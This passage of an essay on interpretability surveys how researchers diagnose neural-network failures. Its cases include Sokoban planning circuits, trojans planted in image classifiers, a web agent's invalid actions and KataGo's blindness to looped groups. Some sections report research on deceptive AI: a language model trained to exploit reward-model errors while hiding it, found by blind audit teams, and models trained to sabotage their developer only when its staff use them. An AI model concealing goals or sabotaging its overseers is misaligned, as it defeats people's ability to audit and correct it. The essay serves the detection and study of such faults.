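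Because the channels have clear meanings, the weights between them are readable too, and the group could trace how a plan forms:

1. Boxes and targets on the screen activate the first squares of possible routes.
2. Small grids of weights, which the group calls plan extension kernels, spread each activation to the next square. A route grows forward from the box and backward from the target, and it turns only when it can't continue straight.
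3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These stop a route from growing, and the same kernels carry them back along it, which erases a dead end.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The group tested the account by erasing what certain channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The group also deleted the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes then stayed active. They found the extension kernels and this competition in four more networks trained with other seeds.

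### Failures the plan explains

This account explains some of the agent's failures. A route grows only a few squares each time the network runs, so the agent may have to move before a long plan is finished. If so, extra time at the start should help, especially on levels with long solutions.

Both predictions hold. Six extra thinking steps, during which the board doesn't change, raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and the gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also examined levels where placing the first box can block the rest. Without extra time, the agent pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early, but it didn't when given six thinking steps. The group is moderately confident that the agent makes this mistake because its plan is unfinished. The agent partly compensates by walking in circles before a push it can't undo,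 and its plan changes 60 percent faster while it does this.

The network fails in a different way on large levels. It was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and its final dense layers accept only that size. When the 2024 group replaced those layers with probes that read the plan, the agent solved a 13-by-17 level.

Much larger boards need longer routes than the kernels can sustain. As a simplified example, suppose a kernel passes 80 percent of an activation to the next square. After 10 squares 11 percent is left, and after 40 almost nothing. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. In the example, multiplying by 1.4 would raise the factor from 0.8 to 1.12, so the activation would no longer fade.

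I would call this a success by the repair test, and a much better one than setting channel 121 to zero in the maze agent.

The researchers knew what the kernels did, worked out why long routes would fail, and changed only those weights. But one solved level isn't enough to judge how reliable the repair is. For that, we would want the success rate on many large boards, and on ordinary boards before and after the change.

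Understanding the mechanism also makes it possible to predict a bad choice. The agent loses 0.1 points with each move, but the route channels don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box and the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Researchers have disagreed about how to describe the planning. Bush and colleagues think it closely resembles a search that works from both ends and evaluates its plans. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing the values of complete plans, because a probe for those values found nothing. The 2025 study suggests that the route activations may serve as the values, since obstacles reduce them and strong activations override weak ones. The explanation of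 the early pushes holds under either description, because it requires only that the plan take time to form.

The group describes its work as partial, and 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The agent still fails some levels even with extra time. Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans in levels it can't normally solve, to push it toward the best solution. If such an edit lets the agent solve a level, the fault must have been in the plan rather than in carrying it out, but this doesn't explain why the wrong plan formed. These are also all capability failures, in which the agent tries to get boxes onto targets and doesn't manage it, so the case can't show that the same methods would uncover a wrong goal.

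### Why the larger network was easier

Researchers can explain failures in a Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters but not in ARC's network with 432, partly because the two groups had different goals. ARC wants to explain its network's whole accuracy, while the Sokoban researchers explained particular kinds of failure. By ARC's standard, the Sokoban network isn't understood either, since nobody can calculate from its weights how many levels it will solve.

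But the Sokoban network also has an advantage unrelated to size. Its channels line up with the squares of the board, and their contents can be described in the game's terms, such as "box", "target" and "push right". The 432-weight network is small enough that anyone can print all its weights on one page and test any change in seconds, so computing time and hidden parts are no longer a problem. It is still hard to explain because each of its dense units depends on many others, and there are no obvious names for what they compute.

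A small network doesn't have to be hard to explain. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), language models wrote the weights of small transformers directly instead of training them on examples. For each of 17 tasks, the researchers took the best network written by one of these models, described it in at most 200 words and had it rebuilt twice from the description. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every original and rebuilt network was 100 percent accurate. The weights were readable because a language model had written them to carry out a plan that could be described, whereas training selects weights only for how well they work.

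ARC's longer-term approach is to have an algorithm find explanations, which don't have to be in human terms. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director argues that people can't tell which new inputs will make a network fail because they don't know why it works. The approach depends on finding an explanation being not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below 50%.

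So far the best results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a calculation from the weights can beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 units. ARC then set up a contest on similar networks with the company AIcrowd, which points out that sampling is a poor way to find rare behavior. A contestant, jamesrahenry, reports in the informal account *predicting a network without running* that purely mathematical methods did worse than clever sampling in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers. One team had tried to save computation by dropping units that were rarely active, but units that fired only once in a thousand times mattered disproportionately, and dropping slightly too many of them doubled the error.

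## Why are there more tools than diagnosed failures?

Many methods are available for finding which parts of an image influenced a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) took 16 of them from a single software library. Yet they observe that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. The cases described so far fit that observation. Several groups have examined the CoinRun and maze agents, but the best-explained failures are the near-ties of a 10-weight network and the unfinished plans of an agent that plays Sokoban.

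There are more tools than diagnosed failures partly because people who build a tool can choose which inputs to demonstrate it on. Suppose a tool gives a clear and correct picture for one input in ten. A developer who tries 40 inputs can expect about four good examples, which is enough for the figures in a paper. Someone who has to explain one particular failure has a 10 percent chance that the same tool will help.

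The developer can also report a score, such as how well the tool's labels match the inputs that activate each feature, and show that it is better than older tools' scores. But a diagnosis starts from a failure that nobody chose, and there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against.

### Demand and incentives

Practitioners have wanted diagnoses for years. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies who built models for purposes such as judging loan applications and planning lung cancer operations. When discussing neural networks, most wanted better tools for understanding how a model arrives at a prediction. One, who worked on object detection for robots, wanted root-cause analysis. Another had tried LIME, a popular attribution method, and found that its results changed a lot with the random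 seed.

According to Hong and colleagues, finding the root cause was particularly hard after a model was deployed, because the fault could also lie in the software around it. One person they interviewed described the "grueling" work of figuring out whether the problem was in the model or the software. A tool for examining only the inside of the network can't settle that question. The interviewers recruited participants through personal contacts, so the sample isn't representative, and the interviews predate today's large language models.

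*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that the field still gives researchers little reason to work on practical problems. A paper can be published for a new method with no application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Interpretability also has no agreed benchmark that a new method must do better on, as most of machine learning does.

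Some of their evidence comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8 percent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. That number is hard to interpret, since one strict reviewer could flag a paper, but people who submit to such a workshop presumably care about applications more than most researchers do. They also discuss a more informative citation study by Mosbach and colleagues (2024). It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and rarely credit a paper with changing how somebody trained, designed or evaluated a model.

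Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and by how well someone has tested those decisions. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as fine-tuning, not just with each other. These standards would reward repairs, but a repair doesn't always require a diagnosis, as the edit to channel 121 in the maze agent showed.

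### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can create an answer key by planting a fault in a network and asking other people to find it. (The saw-blind CoinRun agent had a planted fault too, but nobody had to find it.)

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They placed all the birds in the training photographs in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. They also mislabeled 10 percent of the training images, replaced learned weights with random ones, and showed networks kinds of images missing from their training.

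They then tried 15 attribution methods. The maps highlighted the sky and the bamboo, but they were much less useful for finding wrong labels, because the map for a training image looked similar whether the network had learned the right or the wrong label for it. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

In the second half of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. They firmly rejected the network with wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the network that relied on backgrounds and a sound one. With the two other methods, the median was 4 for the sound network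 and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds, though some people still recommended it. Since everyone saw the predictions along with the maps, we can't tell from the study how much the maps added.

A later study included a control group that saw only the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always came with an irrelevant signal, which was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85 percent switched and sound if fewer than 10 percent did.

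Two hundred people then rated networks that classified dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. One of the two groups received a warning about possible irrelevant signals. Besides attribution maps from a method called SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, and influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

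| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who got no warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one. When people weren't warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV gave some hint of trouble, lowering the faulty network's rating by a point, but none of the tools led people to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV tests a concept that somebody has already thought of, so it doesn't help if nobody suspects the tag.

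The maps could also produce false positives. For dog photographs with a tag, the group compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. With integrated gradients, the similarity was 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't. The method separated the two cases better on X-rays of hands, with similarities of 0.67 and 0.46.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It presents a score for comparing all types of explanation methods when the irrelevant signal is unknown, and concludes that some methods may detect that signal. Both results can be right, because explanations of a faulty network may differ measurably from those of a sound one, but a person who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare them with.

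### Trojans and blind audits

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes. A trojan is a trigger that makes a network give one particular wrong answer. A smiley-face patch made the classifier label any picture "bullfrog", redrawing a picture in the texture of elephant skin made it answer "ice cream", and a real fork in the scene could make it answer "cicada".

The first test gave the 16 attribution methods an unrealistic advantage by using pictures that already contained a trigger. Each method only had to highlight the trigger, but most struggled to do better than an edge detector, which ignores the network.

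They also tested nine methods that generate or assemble image features to push the network toward the wrong answer. These methods don't require a picture containing the trigger. A thousand people viewed the results in ten groups of 100, one group for each method and one for all nine together. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method got people above 50 percent on average. The combination did best, though its lead could be due to chance. Nothing worked on the trojans that changed the style of the whole picture.

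Even 50 percent would overstate what people learned. If a share k of the answers come from recognizing the trigger and the rest are guesses, the success rate is

k + (1 − k)/8

and this equals 0.5 when k is about 0.43. The methods also started from the wrong answer that the trojan produces. An investigator with an unfamiliar network has 1,000 classes to consider and no list of eight suspects. The study doesn't say how people would have done with a simpler search method, so guessing is the only baseline for this part.

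In these tests, people judged networks from pictures that someone else had prepared. A blind audit gives them more freedom. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the company's blind audit of a language model with a planted goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them, but makes systematic errors. The researchers taught the language model about some of these errors and trained it to exploit several of them while hiding that it did so. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

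Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three could study the network's weights and training data, and they combined interpretability tools with searches of the data and attempts to provoke the behavior. The fourth could only send the model questions. This is a much better result than in the trojan study, but it is hard to tell how much the interpretability tools contributed. The right comparison would have been a team with the training data but without the weights.

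Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a copy of the model and its training data, so other researchers can run that comparison. Anthropic has also set up another blind game with three versions of an internal model that it trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. These models generally sabotage only when people at Anthropic use them, so an auditor who tests them in other settings may see nothing wrong, but Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade an audit.

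### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Some natural faults closely resemble the planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detection network that relied on which scanner had made the image, a fault similar to the text tag. But planting a fault makes it easier to find in at least two ways.

The researchers make sure the fault is strong. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as especially strong associations, and think real debugging may be much harder for this reason. In the 2022 study, a network in which the signal changed 50 percent of the answers would have counted as neither faulty nor sound. Natural failures are often in this middle range, as the maze agent's is.

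A planted fault also has a short description, because someone had to think of it first. "A fork makes it say cicada" fully describes what triggers one such error. Casper and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that ordinary people would recognize. The mistakes of ARC's 432-weight network may have no such description, where most of the hidden units do things that people have no word for.

In other respects, a planted fault can be harder to find than a natural one. The hidden objective came from training that rewarded concealment, unlike most natural failures. A trojan is also arbitrary, so knowing how image classifiers usually go wrong doesn't help anyone guess that a fork triggers the label "cicada". A tool might miss arbitrary links and still be good at finding natural shortcuts. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much failing their test counts against a tool.

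I would still take a failure on these tests more seriously than a success. If people can't use a tool to identify a strong, simple fault from eight options, they probably can't use it to identify a weak, complicated one with no options to choose from. A tool that passes may have done so because the fault was strong.

Most of these tests also require only a behavioral explanation. Someone who picks the fork from the list knows what triggers the error, but not which weights connect forks to cicadas or how to remove the connection without damaging anything else.

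### Bad labels and bad features

Investigators who look inside a large network usually rely on other people's tools to label what they find, and these tools can also fail. Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features, can produce too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model label each one and often have another model grade the label.

A label can be poor for two reasons. The feature may respond to unrelated things, so no label would fit and the fault lies in the decomposition. Or the feature may be coherent and the language model failed to identify the pattern. A low grade doesn't show which reason applies, and better instructions for the language model would help only with the second.

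In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system for telling the two apart. Three experts used it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. For each feature, the experts could see text that activated it, labels from three language models, and scores for how well each label separated activating text from other text. Each expert sorted around a hundred features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those decisions sorted the rest. The table shows the resulting shares.

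| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits the feature | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Label misses the feature's pattern | 4.9% | 8.7% | 8.6% |

By this count, the decomposition was responsible for 84 to 90 percent of the bad cases. But most of these verdicts came from the classifier, which was not very good. The group measured quality with macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories, counting rare ones as much as common ones, and is 1 for perfect sorting. The classifier's verdicts scored 0.23 to 0.29 against reference labels that one member of the group had prepared with help from a language model. The three experts' combined verdicts, with manual labels wherever they existed, scored 0.62.

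The main finding doesn't depend only on the classifier, because the decomposition was also at fault in 80 to 89 percent of the failures that the experts identified by hand. But the system chose which features to show the experts, so those failures aren't a random sample. A feature may also look incoherent because its consistent effect is on what the model writes next, which the texts that activate it wouldn't reveal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features might need their own category.

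One of the arbitrary splits shows how a good label can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. If the model made a mistake whenever the first feature was active, a researcher who read its label would wrongly expect "state" to cause the same mistake. The label looks right in every example where the feature is active, so the researcher would notice the exception only by comparing the two features.

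When the group sorted the features by automatic scores alone, 58 percent of those in the reference set that had no coherent pattern passed as well explained. Sorting by scores correctly identified 10 percent of these incoherent features, while the experts and their classifiers together identified 67 to 87 percent. A developer who judged an autoencoder by these scores would have counted many unusable features as successes.

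Human judgment was also fallible. One expert tended to read the suggested labels before the text and later had to reverse three verdicts. For one feature, the suggested label was "missing", and the expert at first found few examples that fit, but on a second look saw the pattern in phrases such as "citation omitted".

### Complete explanations or useful ones?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to the shortage of diagnoses. Some want to keep trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which is one of six research orientations that Barez and colleagues describe. The 10-weight network is the best evidence for this approach, because a full account of its weights showed exactly which pairs it would get wrong. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether anyone can rule out a backdoor by testing a model's behavior alone. But a partial account can't rule one out either, and the largest network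 that researchers can currently explain completely has somewhere between 32 and 432 weights.

Others would start from a practical problem. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach in 2025. As Orgad and colleagues summarize it, researchers should try to solve specific problems and use proxy tasks for those problems to learn quickly whether a method works. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, supports their concern about methods that nobody has tested this way. It found that prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

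I find this approach more promising for diagnosis because researchers start with a failure and test which tools help. Its weakness is that the proxy task may be easier than the real problem, as planted faults probably are, so researchers may select tools that work only on easy cases. David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, objects that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. A method that a better prompt outperforms today might be the only one that works on a failure no prompt triggers.

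Some researchers doubt that explaining networks after training is worth the effort. Casper and colleagues cite an argument by Maya Krishnan (2020) that people who already have the relevant data may learn as much by testing the network on that data as they would from an explanation. With the coin agent, for example, moving the coin revealed more than displaying the agent's features did. Cynthia Rudin (2019) would give up such explanations altogether and use models that are understandable from the start.

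Krishnan's argument is convincing for inputs that somebody has thought to collect, but it doesn't apply to a trigger that is missing from the data. The image-generating methods are meant for that case and have had modest success so far. Rudin's advice works where an understandable model can do the job, but Hong and colleagues note that even a decision tree or a list of rules becomes hard to understand when it is large enough.

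Defenders reply that the methods are young and have already led to repairs. Influence functions are their best example. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabeled training examples, a kind of bug that attribution maps failed to expose in the 2020 study. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original data.

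These repairs trace a problem to the training data and leave the computation inside the network unexplained. That may be all an engineer needs. But tracing the problem to the data doesn't help with the coin agent, because everyone already knows what was wrong with its training levels. Orgad and colleagues also concede that successful applications are a small part of the literature. They ask for patience, partly because the models researchers study took their current form only in the past five years. This is fair for large language models, but CoinRun dates from 2018, and the published agent's weights haven't changed since 2020.

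Researchers could test the tools on natural failures without an answer key. They could give two groups the same failing network, let only one group look inside, and ask both to predict which of 1,000 new inputs it will get wrong. Running the network on those inputs would show which predictions were right. For the maze agent, an explanation based on the network's channels would have to predict better than the formula based on distances.

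## What changes when the failing network is large?

The model that Aghzal and colleagues studied, which operates websites, is about 20,000 times the size of the CoinRun agent. It also writes text, keeps a record of its earlier steps and works on pages that nobody designed for an experiment. Some of these differences make its failures harder to explain, and others make them easier.

### A search box that isn't there

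The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has roughly 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Aghzal and colleagues gave it tasks on live websites, with up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters to use only those actions. The model then wrote one sentence of reasoning and an action.

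The group counted an action as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. Over 300 episodes, the model produced 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6 percent of them. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, for example, it tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link.

A short program can catch all these errors by comparing the action with the list. Developers therefore don't need interpretability to detect the failure, but they might need it to find out why a model that is given the list names an action that isn't on it.

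### Predicting the error

Aghzal and colleagues first trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. The AUC of 0.80 mentioned earlier came from a probe that read layer 18 at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

The group concludes that the model is already committed to the error at that point. But the probe might instead detect pages on which errors are likely, such as those with confusing action lists, even if the model has not yet committed to anything. As with the Craftax agent, it would help to know how well a classifier does given only the text of the prompt.

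The probes did better at a later position, where the model starts to name the page element. They worked well there even on the first layer, which has done very little processing, so some of what they detected may be simple, such as the kind of action the model had just written.

### Correcting it

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese and top-right vectors. Aghzal and colleagues made their vector from the probe:

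h′ = h + αv, where v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Here h is the list of activations at one position in one layer, w is the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of each activation, and α sets the strength. The minus sign makes v point toward valid actions.

The table compares the best results at three positions with the best result from editing selected components, a method described below. I calculated the last column for 1,000 actions, of which 326 would be wrong at the original error rate, without any edit.

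| Edit | Errors repaired | Valid actions broken | Errors left per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% | 264 |
| Steering where the model starts to name the element | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| Steering at the first word of the name | 46.3% | 10.1% | 243 |
| Same vector as in the second row, with a numbered action list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |
| Editing attention heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |

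The study's two best-known results, early prediction and 85 percent repair, come from different probes at different moments. The vector that repairs 85 percent of errors acts after the model has written its reasoning and part of the action. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the early prediction comes from, repairs fewer than half.

The repair rates also seem to come from a small sample. The published percentages match 35 of 41 errors and 9 of 129 valid actions, and 18 of 31 errors with the numbered list. Even so, the drop from 85 to 58 percent is too large to confidently attribute to chance. But the vector still repaired more than half of the errors with the new list, so it must capture more than the prompt's format.

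"Repaired" also means only that the new action is on the list, so the model might still click a link that exists but has nothing to do with the Tesla. If the model made this mistake in fewer than about 8 percent of its actions, the same edit would cause more errors than it prevented, so a developer with a better model might not want to use it.

### Looking for the responsible parts

Each of the model's 28 layers contains attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. According to Aghzal and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already traced some hallucinations to feed-forward networks whose output overwhelmed that of the attention heads. Sun's team studied models that look up documents to answer questions, and found that weakening certain feed-forward networks and strengthening certain heads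 reduced the hallucinations.

This diagnosis is better than most of those described so far because it names parts of a language model as a cause and is supported by a repair. Aghzal and colleagues tested whether it also applied to their web agent. On steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, they amplified each feed-forward network's output tenfold and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these differed from the agent's natural errors, which were sensible phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Amplifying layer 15, for example, turned one valid name into "VA R-1000000000".

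The best of the dozens of combinations the group then tried repaired 8.9 percent of the errors. It tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. When the group also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27, 27.6 percent of the valid actions broke. The failures in the two studies may both be called hallucination, but a cause that explains one kind apparently explains little of the other.

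The group had more success in finding which part of the prompt matters. They took cases in which the agent had written "Search" and added noise to the model's representation of one part of the prompt. The probability of "Search" fell to 0.33 when they disturbed the action list, but was still 0.67 when they disturbed the task description. If the agent were simply ignoring the list and following its own plan, the wrong answer should have depended more on the task. But the list is much longer, so noise there may just do more damage.

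To trace the effect, they restored the undisturbed activations one layer and position at a time. Restoring them at the last layer produced the largest recovery, but this may amount to little more than putting back the answer.

The source of a decision also differed from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before. Its choice then stayed the same when the group disturbed the action list, because it could copy the element's name from its history. This is another case of two sufficient causes, but here the backup is in the input.

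### Features learned from ordinary text

Aghzal and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, the tool that failed to separate the keys and the gem in the Heist agent. It rewrites a layer's activations as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder in this study had 131,072 features, with about 64 active at each position in the text.

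The group looked for features whose activity differed between hallucinated and valid cases. The ten with the largest differences mostly made the model more likely to produce words unrelated to the error. They suspect that the autoencoder had learned the features of ordinary text and missed those that matter when a model operates a website.

That is plausible, but the test was narrow. It used only the model's last layer, while the most effective steering vectors came from layers 17 and 18. A feature's effect on the next word also doesn't always show what the feature represents. Barez and colleagues list other problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed. An autoencoder trained on web-agent data would be a fairer test.

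### Nothing to compare the error with

Activation patching needs matched inputs, like the two CoinRun frames that differ only in a coin, but the web agent's valid and hallucinated actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by taking a step with a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the model again. The model hallucinated in 38 percent of cases, little more than its overall rate of 32.6 percent, so the deletion seems mostly to have made it choose again.

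The two runs then diverged. At the next step they chose the same action 28 percent of the time, and their pages shared only about half their words. Swapping activations between them after that would mean very little.

Even a pair that worked at the first step would test a slightly different problem. It could show what the model does when its preferred action is missing, but in the original problem the model names something else when usable actions are available.

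This difficulty has more to do with live websites than with the network's size. Researchers could build artificial sites and change one button at a time, though they might then be studying a simpler failure.

The study's probe predicts many of the errors, and steering corrects many of them. To explain the errors, we would also need to know why the model chooses "Search" on one page and a listed link on another, and which change to the page would reverse its choice. Aghzal and colleagues don't claim to have found that.

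### A Go program with a blind spot

Researchers can make nearly perfect matched pairs with the Go program KataGo, which combines a convolutional network of about 40 layers with look-ahead search and plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

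Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, yet it won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, which it then captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games.

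Wang and colleagues then looked inside the network. They took a position with a complete loop and broke the loop by changing the color of one stone. The best moves and the groups' liberties stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels responded differently across the entire board. The same channels also differed between this network and a later version trained on looped positions. Changing a stone had no such effect in a control position where the loop was already broken.

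This is good evidence that those channels respond to loops, but Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be the root cause, because the two versions of the network already differ noticeably around layer 21. The experiment also only compared activations. To test whether the channels cause the error, someone would have to change them and see whether KataGo then judged the group correctly.

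KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed a mechanism in a discussion under the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer passes information only between neighboring points. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can come back around and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 6 liberties. After 40 steps in one direction, a running total has gone around twice and reached 12, so a group in danger looks safe.

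According to Wu, large loops that matter probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the mistake. He was more than 70 percent confident that the explanation was broadly right. The post's author doubted that it was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which some of a group's liberties are inside the group. Wu answered that breaking the loop removes the misjudgment, even if the inner group stays surrounded. That is strong evidence that loops matter, but it doesn't show that the network counts the way he describes.

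Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the role of the architecture by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program played at a professional level but still lost to attacks that used looped groups. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself.

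The result shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution. But two networks can fail in the same way for different reasons, so KataGo's network may still count liberties twice. The result also doesn't contradict the part of Wu's explanation about the rarity of loops. A more direct test would be to look for the running totals. If Wu is right, they should keep growing from layer to layer around a loop and stop growing when one stone breaks the loop.

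The failure is well documented, but its mechanism is still in dispute. Researchers can locate a skill in such a network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* identifies a very small set of components in another Go program, Leela Zero, that affect how it evaluates ladders, a kind of chase across the board. The paper leaves open whether a mechanism for counting liberties explains the looped attack.

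Further training hasn't removed the weakness either. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from looped positions, and the original opponent stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new opponent that won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defense, after which another new opponent beat it in 81 percent of games at a lower search setting. Both new opponents still used loops, in slightly different shapes.

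Putting a few coins in unusual places during training greatly reduced the coin agent's failure, and nobody had to know which computation was at fault. KataGo's developers tried a similar remedy, but it mostly protected the program against the shapes it had practiced on. If they knew the mechanism behind the failure, they could check whether more practice had replaced the faulty calculation or only taught the network more exceptions to it.

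### Activations that turn into words

Large language models have an advantage over game-playing networks because researchers can often turn their activations into words. The logit lens does this by taking a middle layer's activations and applying the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word.

Aghzal and colleagues used it where the web agent names a page element. In hallucinated cases, layers 21 to 27 settled on words such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. In valid cases, the same layers settled on the right words for the page.

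This suggests that the model predicts what a website should generally offer without adjusting for this particular page. Nobody could read anything so specific from the later layers of the CoinRun agent. But the logit lens shows the wrong answer emerging without showing why the action list fails to prevent it. However natural this explanation sounds, it is a hunch that needs the same testing as a bright spot on a saliency map.

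Researchers can also use the language model itself to explain its activations. Barez and colleagues describe methods that have a model put them into words, and others that train a model to answer questions about them. These methods offer a far richer vocabulary than "coin" or "saw", but the answers can be wrong, and the survey includes procedures for checking models' self-reports.

The web agent also writes a sentence of reasoning before every action. If it writes that it will search for the car and then names a search field, the mistaken plan is visible in the text. But Arcuschin and colleagues reported in 2025 that written reasoning isn't always faithful to what a model computes. A researcher could test whether the sentence affects the action by replacing it with one about opening the "Shop" menu and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model then clicked "Shop", the sentence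 would be part of the cause. If it still named a search field, the commitment to searching would have to lie elsewhere in the prompt or in the network.
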